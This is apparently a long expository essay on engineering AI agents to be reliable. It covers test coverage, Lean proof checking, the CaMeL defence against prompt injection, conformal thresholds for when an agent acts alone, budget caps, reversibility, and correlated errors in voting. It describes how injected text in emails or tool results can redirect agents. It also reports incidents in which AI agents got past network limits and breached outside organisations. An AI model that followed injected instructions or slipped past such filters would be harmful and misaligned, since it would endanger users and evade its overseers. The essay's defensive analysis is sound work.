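A unit test can catch that mistake because it runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right one, but it gives no guarantee about other inputs. If a program passes n tests drawn at random from the cases it will meet in use, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 passes support a failure rate below about 1%.

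Sha's sorting example shows what a complete check looks like. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They put the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. The wrapper then checks that the items are in order and that the program finished on time. If not, the slow program does the sorting. The output is correct no matter who or what proposed the arrangement. The wrapper needs both the restriction on changing items and the order check, because a check of order alone would accept an empty list.

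Few programs have such a complete test, and coding agents make the gaps more important by trying again until the tests pass. Suppose each attempt is right with probability c, and the tests accept every right program and a share a of the wrong ones. If the attempts are independent, the share of wrong programs among those that pass is

(1 − c)a / [c + (1 − c)a]

If the tests accept 5% of wrong programs (a = 5%), then 4.8% of the programs they accept are wrong on a task the agent gets right half the time. On a task the agent gets right 5% of the time, 49% of accepted programs are wrong. Tests that are adequate for easy work therefore accept about as many wrong programs as right ones on hard work.

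Permissions limit actions directly. An agent without a tool for deleting files can't delete any, however badly the model reasons, unless it has another way to reach them. An allow-list names the websites, recipients or commands an agent may use and blocks all others, including ones nobody thought of. This guarantee is much broader than a set of tests can give. But an agent can still do damage with the actions it is allowed to take, such as refunding the wrong customer. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept that restricting actions makes agents less versatile. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

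### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics provides the best case for deterministic checking. In Lean, the proof checker used in Hilbert, a small part of the program called the kernel makes the final check on each proof. As long as the kernel is correct, Lean will not accept a false theorem, even if the model writes thousands of wrong proofs.

Research mathematics is slow to verify without such a check. In February 2026 an internal OpenAI model attempted ten research problems set by mathematicians, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review. By early August the company had Lean proofs for its claims. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes solutions to problems 146 and 180 on the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Finding the solutions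 cost about $2,000 in tokens, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model also translated each argument into Lean.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so a reader has good reason to treat them differently from the formally proved ones, even though the same model produced both.

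Even after a proof has been checked, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone might write it for Lean as "for every N there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, with p − q ≤ 2", forgetting to take the absolute value of the difference. If p is the smaller prime, p − q is negative, so the condition is always met. The statement then follows directly from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept a two-line proof of it, but the twin prime conjecture would remain unproved.

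Reading a statement takes far less work than reading a long proof, so the checker still saves a lot of effort. The risk is greater when one model writes both the argument and the formal statement, because a misreading of the problem can affect both.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. SiliconANGLE reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Other people had already published the solutions, but Lean would still have accepted formal proofs of all ten.

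### CaMeL

Prompt injection works because an agent receives its user's instructions and other people's text in one stream. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich said in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become better at separating instructions from data but are "very, very far from being reliable". He helped design CaMeL, a defense that doesn't depend on the model's ability to tell the two apart (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025).

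CaMeL consists of two language models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs programs. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The first model receives only this request, never the email, and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. The interpreter runs the program and calls the second model to extract the address. The second model reads the email but has no tools, so it can only return an address.

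The interpreter also labels every value with its source and the people who may read it, and fixed policies use these labels. For example, a policy might allow the agent to send email only to trusted recipients. The interpreter would then ask the user before sending anything to an unknown address that came from an email.

The design guarantees that nothing the agent reads along the way can add an action to the plan. The text can still influence the values an action uses, which is why CaMeL needs policies, and it can influence which of the plan's existing branches the interpreter follows. The second model may also misread a harmless email.

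### What CaMeL costs

The first model has to plan without seeing any of the data the task involves. In the designers' own tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle email, banking and similar jobs, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

Later tests found a larger drop in success rates. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran five models on 112 professional tasks that needed a team of agents. Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, even with no policies switched on. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points.

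Policies further reduce the number of tasks a system completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Turning on its policies reduced its successes in 48 attempts from 32 to 18 with one model and from 34 to 18 with another. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped every attack in a larger test but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. Both sets of results come from people who built competing systems and may not have got the best out of CaMeL. But a poor set-up doesn't easily explain the drop on the banking tasks, because Garby and colleagues used the same set-up with the policies on and off.

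Planning in advance is hardest for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because it normally looks at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write instructions for each situation that might arise. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan went unused in each run. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without these restrictions.

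Better models seem to reduce the drawbacks of deterministic checks, but they may also reduce the need for them. In a second test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. The researchers warn that the attacks may have been too weak to show general resistance. Even for attacks of the same kind, the result is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.4%. Willison thinks a defence that works 99% of the time is inadequate for security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

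### Extending the guarantee

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. When one agent gives work to another, its instructions may include text it has read, which the second agent then treats as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any hierarchy of agents that has a source of untrusted data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own copy of it. They then changed the interpreter to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack succeeded after this change, but it lowered the agents' success rate on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

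*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. One rule requires an agent that assists a company's security staff to close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL's own policies can't easily express this rule because they apply to one action at a time, and the agent breaks the rule by leaving an action out.

CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every state the agent could be in and every step it could take from there. A deterministic program then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the language model receives a description of the path and repairs the plan. The map simplifies loops by allowing any number of repetitions, so the search can block a safe plan because of a violation that would never occur.

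Garby and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost work by letting their agent's planner declare in advance that it will accept a particular piece of untrusted data for a particular purpose. The agent succeeded in 36 of 48 banking attempts with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file requested, and the file was not genuine. A rule about where data comes from can't separate a real request from a false one in the same file, so it must either allow all such payments or forbid them all.

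They also proved, in Lean, that the software running their agent tracks data flow correctly. CaMeL has no such proof, and they found mistakes in how its interpreter labels data. A deterministic check can contain ordinary programming errors, so its guarantee can be relied on only to the extent that someone has verified the check.

### When nobody can write the full rule

Many tasks have no complete specification. A program can check that a summary is short and that every number in it appears in the original, but the summary may leave out the most important number. Nobody can write a test for whether a paper is good when two NeurIPS committees can't agree on which papers to accept.

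Supporters of fixed limits reply that a partial rule can often prevent the worst outcomes. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more painkiller after surgery. Engineers can't verify the patient's decisions, but the pump can still be safe if it never delivers more than a set dose, and they can set that limit without a theory of how much pain relief is best. This reply is persuasive for measurable harms, such as an overdose or an excessive payment. It is much weaker for a misleading summary or an unfair decision, where the harm lies in a quality that the rule can't express.

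Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that this burden falls on users, and warns that people who have to approve too many actions may start approving everything. Willison finds such policies hard to think through even after two decades of work on application security.

CaMeLoT can use a language model to translate rules from plain English into logic. A fixed step rejects translations that are malformed or name nonexistent tools, but a well-formed rule may still differ from what the user meant, and the verifier will then enforce the wrong rule exactly as written. As with Lean, a person has to read the formal rule and decide whether it is right.

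### Limits that fail every time

A deterministic check that gets a case wrong will get it wrong on every run. Suppose a company blocks refunds above $500, and an agent mistakenly sends one customer three refunds of $400. Each refund passes the check, and repeating the check would not change the result. Once someone finds the mistake, an engineer can change the rule to limit each customer's total refunds, and the check will then block the same sequence every time.

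A faulty limit can remain in place for a long time before someone finds it. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run.

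A correctly configured limit might have prevented these incidents, and better judgement by the model would have been a less certain protection, so they don't refute the case for deterministic limits. But they are evidence against treating a limit as a guarantee just because it is deterministic. A network restriction protects only the routes it covers, and a capable agent may try many routes during an ordinary task. The people who set the limit have to find all of those routes, so testing the limit is as necessary as writing it.

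### How far formal guarantees can reach

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes the most ambitious case for this view. It proposes that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. It compares these systems to critical infrastructure, which already has to meet strict standards. The approach needs a mathematical model of how the world responds to the system's actions, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

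Critics doubt that the first two can be good enough. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, and that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it. In the braking car example, the decision module assumed that the brakes could slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. If the road is wet and they manage only 4, the car needs 50 metres to stop and hits the obstacle 45 metres away, even though every calculation in the module was correct. A designer can assume weaker braking, but the car will then drive more slowly on dry roads too. Modelling how people will react to an AI system's advice is far harder, because no known equation describes their behaviour.

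Supporters can answer that engineers already use imperfect models to certify aircraft, by making cautious assumptions and allowing a margin for error. Writing the assumptions down also lets other people test them, whereas developers who rely on votes or on a model's good record usually leave theirs unstated. That is a strong reason to use formal methods where a good model exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one for a general-purpose agent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* claims only that the lines of research it describes could plausibly produce such guarantees. The successes so far are in mathematics and software, where the checker can examine the proof or code directly instead of relying on a description of it.

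## Decision rules that limit when a system may act

When no program can test whether an output is right, engineers can still set rules in advance for when the system may act alone, when it must hand the case to a person, and how much it may spend or change before it stops. These rules limit the harm the model's mistakes can do, but they don't make the model more predictable.

### When acting costs less than checking

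Suppose an action has probability p of being wrong, a wrong action costs L, and a review costs c and always finds the mistake. Acting without review costs pL on average, so the system should act alone only if

pL < c, or p < c/L

If a wrong action costs $1,000 and a review costs $15, the system should send a case to review when the probability of error is above 1.5%. The expected cost of a case then never exceeds $15, however unreliable the model is. If reviewers find only 60% of mistakes, a review prevents only 60% of the expected loss, so the threshold rises to 2.5% and the expected cost can exceed $15.

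Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, traces rules that limit when a system may act to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems. The comparison that decides whether the system may act is best left to ordinary code. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that telling language models the costs changed when they asked for help only if the models used extended thinking.

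Declining to answer is called abstention. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measures it by coverage, the share of cases the system answers itself, and risk, the error rate among those answers. Lower risk usually means lower coverage. For example, suppose a system can sort 1,000 cases into 600 with a 1% error rate, 300 with 5% and 100 with 30%. Answering every case gives a risk of 5.1%, while answering only the first 600 reduces risk to 1% and coverage to 60%.

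| Rule | Error rate when acting alone | Errors and reviews together |
|---|---|---|
| Act on all 1,000 | 5.1% | $51,000 |
| Act on the safest 900 | 2.3% | $22,500 |
| Act on the safest 600 | 1.0% | $12,000 |
| Review everything | – | $15,000 |

Acting on 900 cases costs more than reviewing all of them, even though the error rate is only 2.3%. This average doesn't show that each action in the middle group has an expected loss of $50, while a review would cost $15.

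### Acting only when two runs agree

A system can find doubtful cases by running the model twice and acting only if the answers match. Suppose the model answers yes-or-no questions and errs 10% of the time, independently on each run. Both runs are right on 81% of cases and both are wrong on 1%, so the system acts on 82% of cases and hands over the other 18%. About 1.2% of the answers it accepts are wrong (1/82), just below the 1.5% threshold.

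Now suppose a common cause, such as an ambiguous instruction, makes both runs wrong in a further 2% of cases, while the other 98% behave as before. The share of accepted answers that are wrong becomes

(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.82) ≈ 3.6%

Each accepted answer now has an expected loss of $36, so the company would do better to review everything. It couldn't detect this from how often the runs agree, because the agreement rate is about 82% in both situations. Requiring three matching runs would lower the error rate only to about 2.9%, because the third run repeats the shared mistake. The system would also send 26% of cases to review.

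Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, found that unanimous answers were often wrong. They tested eight models on 1,700 multiple-choice questions: 1,200 on graduate-level subjects from the SuperGPQA benchmark and 500 from law exams in LEXam. Each model answered every question eight times, with the options in different orders. Six were general language models, and two were versions of TypeSafe's Jev, which assigns a probability directly to each option instead of writing an answer.

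| Model | Same answer all eight times | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 80.9% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.5–76.5% | 19.0–20.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 46.0% | 18.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.0% | 17.8% |
| Jev 1.13 and 1.14 | 57.7–59.1% | 36.7–37.9% |

GPT-6.1-sol got 28.5% of the questions wrong in their original order. On about 17% of the questions, it chose the same wrong option in all eight runs. If each run had failed independently at the 28.5% rate, all eight would have been wrong on about one question in 23,000.

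The questions were hard, and the language models ran with low reasoning effort, so unanimous answers may be more accurate elsewhere. On 300 questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, 8.1% to 8.7% of Jev's unanimous answers were wrong. Changing the order also exposed some mistakes, since about 45% of Jev's unanimous answers were wrong when it saw the main set of questions in the same order eight times.

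Runs that work in different ways may share fewer mistakes. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) had models solve mathematical and financial problems both by reasoning in prose, which can lead to arithmetic slips, and by writing a program, which may express the problem wrongly. Two samples were enough to settle 78.6% of the problems, where a standard vote might use 40. The paper reports that over 99% of the answers on which the methods agreed were "safe", meaning that the answer was right or the full vote would also have been wrong. Stopping early therefore loses very little compared with a full vote, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the accepted answers were correct.

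### Adding runs where they are needed

When two runs disagree, the system can try again before involving a person. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) tested a rule that runs a model twice, accepts the answer if both runs agree, and otherwise runs it twice more and takes the most common of the four answers. On 498 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, Qwen3.5-9B got 88.4% right with this rule, 88.3% when it always ran four times, and 86.5% with a single run. The rule used 39% fewer tokens than always running four times. Only 11.3% of the questions needed the extra runs, but those runs were about twice as long as average, so the rule saved fewer tokens than it would have if all runs were the same length.

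Many stopping rules end sampling once enough answers agree. MAKER's rule keeps voting until one answer leads by three votes, and the one described in *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) stops once all the answers in a recent window agree. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method, needed up to 7.9 times fewer samples with less than 0.1% loss of accuracy. It also argues that strong models now need only one run for most problems. These rules reduce the number of samples that voting needs, but they can't correct a mistake that the first runs share, because they stop sampling when the runs agree.

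A system can also choose how much redundancy to use before it runs anything. Li and Du (2026), in *HACO*, treat each model in each data-centre region as a separate candidate for a step of an agent's work. Their program ranks the candidates by past quality, reliability and speed, and adds them to the group until

1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)… ≥ τ

Here each R is a cautious estimate of one candidate's chance of success, and τ is the target. If every candidate has an R of 0.8, one candidate is enough for a target of 0.70, but a target of 0.95 requires two, which together give 0.96. On a benchmark of chart-drawing tasks, raising the target from 0.70 to 0.95 cut the share of failed steps from 1.87% to 0.17%, but used more tokens.

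The formula assumes candidates fail independently, so it overstates the benefit if one outage can stop several of them. HACO returns the output of the highest-ranked candidate that finishes successfully, without comparing answers. It therefore protects mainly against failed calls and poor connections, and much less against convincing wrong answers.

### Setting the threshold from past cases

A developer can set the threshold for acting from past cases with known answers, called calibration cases. Conformal methods do this with a mathematical guarantee.

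Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The developer scores the right answer to each of n calibration cases, giving higher scores to answers the model rates as less plausible, and sorts the scores in ascending order. For an error rate of α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and α at 10%, it is the 90th score. For a new case, the system returns every answer that scores at or below the cut-off. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them, so the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 90%.

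A system could act when the set contains one answer and hand over the case otherwise. But the 90% applies to all cases together. If 60% of the sets contain one answer and all the failures are among them, one in six of the system's actions is wrong.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to other kinds of loss, as long as the loss never rises when the system becomes more cautious. For an agent that acts when its confidence is above a threshold, the loss could be 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right action or a handover. The procedure, which *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) sets out, chooses the least cautious threshold for which

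(total loss on the n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration cases and α at 1%, the threshold may allow at most nine wrong actions, because the calculation adds 1 to the count in case the system acts wrongly on the new case. This guarantees at most a 1% probability of a wrong action on the next case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases, so a developer with an unlucky sample may get a threshold that is too lenient.

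The guarantee also allows more than 1% of the system's actions to be wrong. If the system acts on only a fifth of cases, wrong actions on 1% of all cases are 5% of its actions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes other methods that control the error rate among accepted answers. The basic procedure can't do this because a stricter threshold sometimes raises that error rate, by removing a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

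Kotte tested a method that keeps the error rate among accepted answers at or below a target with 90% confidence. The simplest version adds a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n) to the error rate on the n accepted calibration cases, and the sum must not exceed the target. With 1,000 accepted cases, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a developer who wants an error rate of at most 5% must observe no more than about 1.1% on those cases.

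No method can avoid a minimum amount of abstention. Suppose a model would be wrong on a share μ of all cases, and the target for the cases it answers is α. Even if it declines only cases it would have got wrong, it must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

A model that errs on 24% of cases must hand over at least 15.6% of all cases to reduce its error rate on the rest to 10%. The two-run rule reduced an error rate of 10% to 1.2% by handing over 18% of cases. A perfect detector of errors would have achieved the same reduction by handing over 8.9%, about half as many.

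Kotte ran 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, using six openly available models. The tasks included extracting names from text, answering questions and filling in structured records. The method could certify only 51 to 80 of the combinations, depending on the formula for the margin, mostly because the models made too many errors. The guarantees it did give were dependable. Over five random splits of the data, each formula certified between 261 and 409 thresholds, and only one of them exceeded its target.

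*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports a similar limitation for a medical model that keeps learning while in use. The model failed on 28.5% of a stream of exam questions, and no method could safely act on any of them with a risk limit of 20% or 25%. With a limit of 30%, the paper's own method acted and stayed within the limit in all 20 runs. A better confidence score can let a system abstain less often. *IntroConformal* (2026) compares two scores for models that describe images, and both meet the same risk limit, but one leads to much less abstention.

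### When new cases differ from old ones

Conformal guarantees require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. A new type of customer, a change in the tax rules or an update to the model can break this condition. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 tests. The models were wrong on at least 40% of cases in the new datasets, so any rule that met the target would have had to decline at least a third of them.

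Another method in Kotte's study stayed within the target in all 16 tests by updating its rule as results arrived and abstaining whenever it couldn't show that acting was safe. The method needed the right answer to every case, including those it declined. People who handle the declined cases can supply some of these answers, but the operator also has to find out how the system's own actions turned out.

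The labels on the calibration answers must also be correct. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) finds that, for models that write database queries, the labelling method determines the risk stated in the guarantee. If answers are labelled by running the query, a wrong query counts as correct when it happens to return the right rows.

Decision rules are also harder to apply to agents because each action can change the cases that follow. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone, limiting the rate of harmful actions to a level the user sets. If one wrong tap opens an unfamiliar screen, the next decision may not resemble the calibration cases.

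### Caps on retries and spending

A cap limits losses without requiring an estimate of how often the model is wrong. An agent that may issue at most 50 refunds a day, of at most $200 each, can't pay out more than $10,000 a day, even if every refund is a mistake.

A cap on retries limits how many chances a wrong output has to pass a check. Suppose an agent can't solve a task at all, and its tests accept 5% of wrong programs, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one wrong program passes is about 14% with three attempts and 92% with 50. The agent should therefore stop after a few failures and report that it has failed.

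Spending needs a limit too, because a loop of retries that cost a few cents each can run up a bill of thousands of dollars. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. An alert after each call comes too late to prevent the spending, so the program has to estimate the cost beforehand and refuse the call if too little money is left. For a single agent, a four-line counter kept spending within its cap in all 30 tests.

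A spending cap needs more care when several agents share one budget. If three agents each read a balance of $10 before any of them pays, and each then spends $6, they spend $18 in total. In Khan's tests, a shared counter with this flaw exceeded its cap in all 30 runs. A version that locked the balance while one agent was using it never did.

These caps still depend on the cost estimate. Khan's default estimate set aside four to six times the actual cost, which could stop useful work early. The estimate can also be too low for reasoning models, whose makers charge for hidden tokens that the usual output limit doesn't cover. *SPOQ* (2026) recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, a slowdown at 90% and a full stop at 100%.

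### Actions that someone can undo

Being able to undo a mistake lowers its cost, so the system may act alone at a higher probability of error. If someone always notices the $1,000 mistake in time and can reverse it for $50, the threshold for that probability rises from 1.5% to 30%. If people miss one mistake in ten, the average cost is $145 and the threshold falls to about 10%.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are. The safest class covers tools that only read information, and the next covers tools whose changes the user can reverse exactly. The least reversible class includes tools that send content to outsiders, since deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's program asks for approval before any action in the three least reversible classes, and it treats unknown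 tools as irreversible. Of the 536 tools they rated, 62.1% are in the safest class and 21.5% are in the least reversible.

Some actions that seemed reversible were not. In one experiment, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased changes that someone else had made since. A program that merged the versions could keep both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but not when they overlapped.

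The ratings are also open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 matched the original list, and nearly all the others moved to a less reversible class. Approvals take time as well. Applied to 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack, the rule would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run.

*POLAR* (2026) rates each action's reversibility on a graded scale instead of assigning the action to a class. Ways to roll back changes are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found them in only 27 of 435 works on agents' memory and state.

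### Whether confidence estimates are good enough

One objection to all these thresholds is that an operator who knew which answers were likely to be wrong would already have solved most of the problem. Models' own estimates can be poor. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its most confident group of answers, but only about 82% of them were right. If each mistake loses $1,000, the stated confidence implies an expected loss of about $20 per answer, but the actual expected loss is about $180. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

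*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model did not give the best confidence estimates, and several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported its confidence honestly. Two models did better than the human tester.

A threshold can still work when the model's percentages are wrong, as long as right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Developers can then use past results to measure how accurate the answers at each score are. A developer who finds that answers scored "98%" are right 82% of the time can use 82% in the cost calculation. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances when it attempted 100 open conjectures in geometry, but tended to give higher probabilities to the ones it settled.

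In Kotte's tests, the score that worked best on seven of eight datasets was how often repeated runs gave the same answer. On one set of trivia questions, a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one about 82% of the time. Scores based on the probabilities of individual tokens were only slightly better than chance on most tasks. Agreement is therefore useful for ranking cases, but the developer still has to measure how often unanimous answers are wrong.

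These rules do depend on an estimate, as the objection says, but measuring an error rate over many similar cases is easier than knowing whether one particular answer is right. That advantage shrinks as mistakes become more expensive. If a mistake costs $1 million and a review still costs $15, the threshold is an error rate of 0.0015%. A developer would need about 200,000 similar cases without a single error to show with 95% confidence that the system meets it. Few developers will have such a record for a new kind of action, so a hard cap or compulsory review is better there than a confidence threshold.

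## Whether the components fail on the same cases

Suppose three components each answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly on 10% of cases. How often a majority vote of the three is wrong also depends on whether they fail on the same cases.

| How the errors fall | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| No two components ever err on the same case | 0% |
| Each component errs independently | 2.8% |
| All three always err together | 10% |
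| Errors always come in pairs | 15% |

In the last row, each of the three pairs errs together on 5% of cases. Every component is still wrong 10% of the time, but the vote is wrong more often than any of them. Testing each component separately would give the same result for all four systems. The systems differ in the number of coincident failures, in which two or more components fail on the same case.

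Hardware engineers often have good reason to expect parts to fail almost independently, because wear in one part has little to do with wear in another. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the same doesn't follow for software. Programs fail because of design mistakes rather than wear, and several designers can make the same mistake.

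### How separate work produces shared failures

An obvious remedy is to have different people write each program without consulting each other. Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why this may not be enough. Imagine all the programs that developers might write to meet a given specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If two developers work separately, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

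E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it can't be negative. Separately written programs therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose that several teams write programs without copying from each other, and each program fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. Now suppose that all the failures come from a hard 2% of inputs, on which each program has a 50% chance of failing. Each program still fails on 1% of inputs, but two programs both fail on 0.5%, which is 50 times the rate expected under independence. A majority vote of three programs is wrong on half the hard inputs, or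 1% of all inputs, so it is no more reliable than a single program.

Littlewood and Miller extended this model to programs developed by two different methods, A and B. The probability that both fail becomes

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then does better than it would if the two failed independently. This is the theoretical case for combining different models or ways of working instead of repeating one of them. It depends on different inputs being hard for different methods, which only testing can establish.

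### A floor that more voters can't lower

Suppose nine models answer a yes-or-no question after reading the same document. In 98% of cases the document is sound, and each model errs 10% of the time, independently. In the other 2% it is misleading, and each errs 90% of the time. The majority is wrong in about 0.09% of the ordinary cases and 99.9% of the misleading ones, so its overall error rate is

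0.98 × 0.09% + 0.02 × 99.9% ≈ 2.1%

Each model is wrong on 11.6% of all cases. Nine independent voters with that error rate would produce a wrong majority 0.18% of the time, so the common cause makes the vote wrong nearly 12 times as often. Adding voters removes the few remaining errors in ordinary cases but makes failure on the misleading documents more certain, so the error rate can't fall below about 2%, however many models vote.

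Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If those circumstances reduce the voters' accuracy but never push it below one half, the majority still converges on the right answer, though more slowly.

Researchers often summarise shared errors as an effective number of voters. Let c be the correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. From case to case, the share of n voters who are wrong varies as much as it would among

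n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent voters. This can never exceed 1/c. At a correlation of 0.1, a committee of 1,000 is worth about ten independent voters.

In the example with the misleading documents, c is about 0.12, so the nine models are equivalent to about 4.5 independent voters. But the formula matches the spread of the votes, not the error rate of the majority, so it can overstate a large committee's reliability. By this formula, 99 of these models are equivalent to 7.6 independent voters. A majority of seven independent voters would be wrong about 0.5% of the time, but a majority of the 99 models is wrong about 2% of the time. An engineer therefore needs to know how often most of the voters are wrong together, which can't be determined from the average correlation alone.

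Safety engineers use a simpler model of common causes, the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures have a cause that makes all the components fail at once. If three components each err 10% of the time and a tenth of those errors have a common cause, the majority errs 3.3% of the time instead of 2.8%. If each component errs only 1% of the time, the majority errs 0.12% of the time instead of 0.03%, about four times as often. Common causes matter more as components improve, because voting removes nearly all of the independent errors and leaves the shared ones.

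A common cause also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that the answer is correct. In the example, all nine models agree on 39% of cases, and about 2% of those answers are wrong, which is hardly better than the 2.1% for all votes. A designer who sends only the close votes to a reviewer would miss nearly all the cases with a misleading document.

In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) calculates when close votes are the right ones to check. The model has nine voters that normally err 20% of the time, a common cause of error in 10% of cases, and a checker that errs 2% of the time. The system can check only about a quarter of the votes.

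| Votes checked | Final error if voters err 80% under the common cause | Final error if they err 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| The closest | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| A random selection | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Those with the largest expected benefit | 7.9% | 6.7% |

When the common cause misleads voters 90% of the time, the votes most worth checking are the unanimous ones, 24% of which are wrong. These results are calculated exactly from assumed error rates, without running any language models. The calculations also assume that the common cause doesn't affect the checker, but it may if the checker is another model that reads the same document.

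### Programs written by students and by coding agents

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the programs on each input and uses the majority output. Supporters of the method expected the programs to fail independently.

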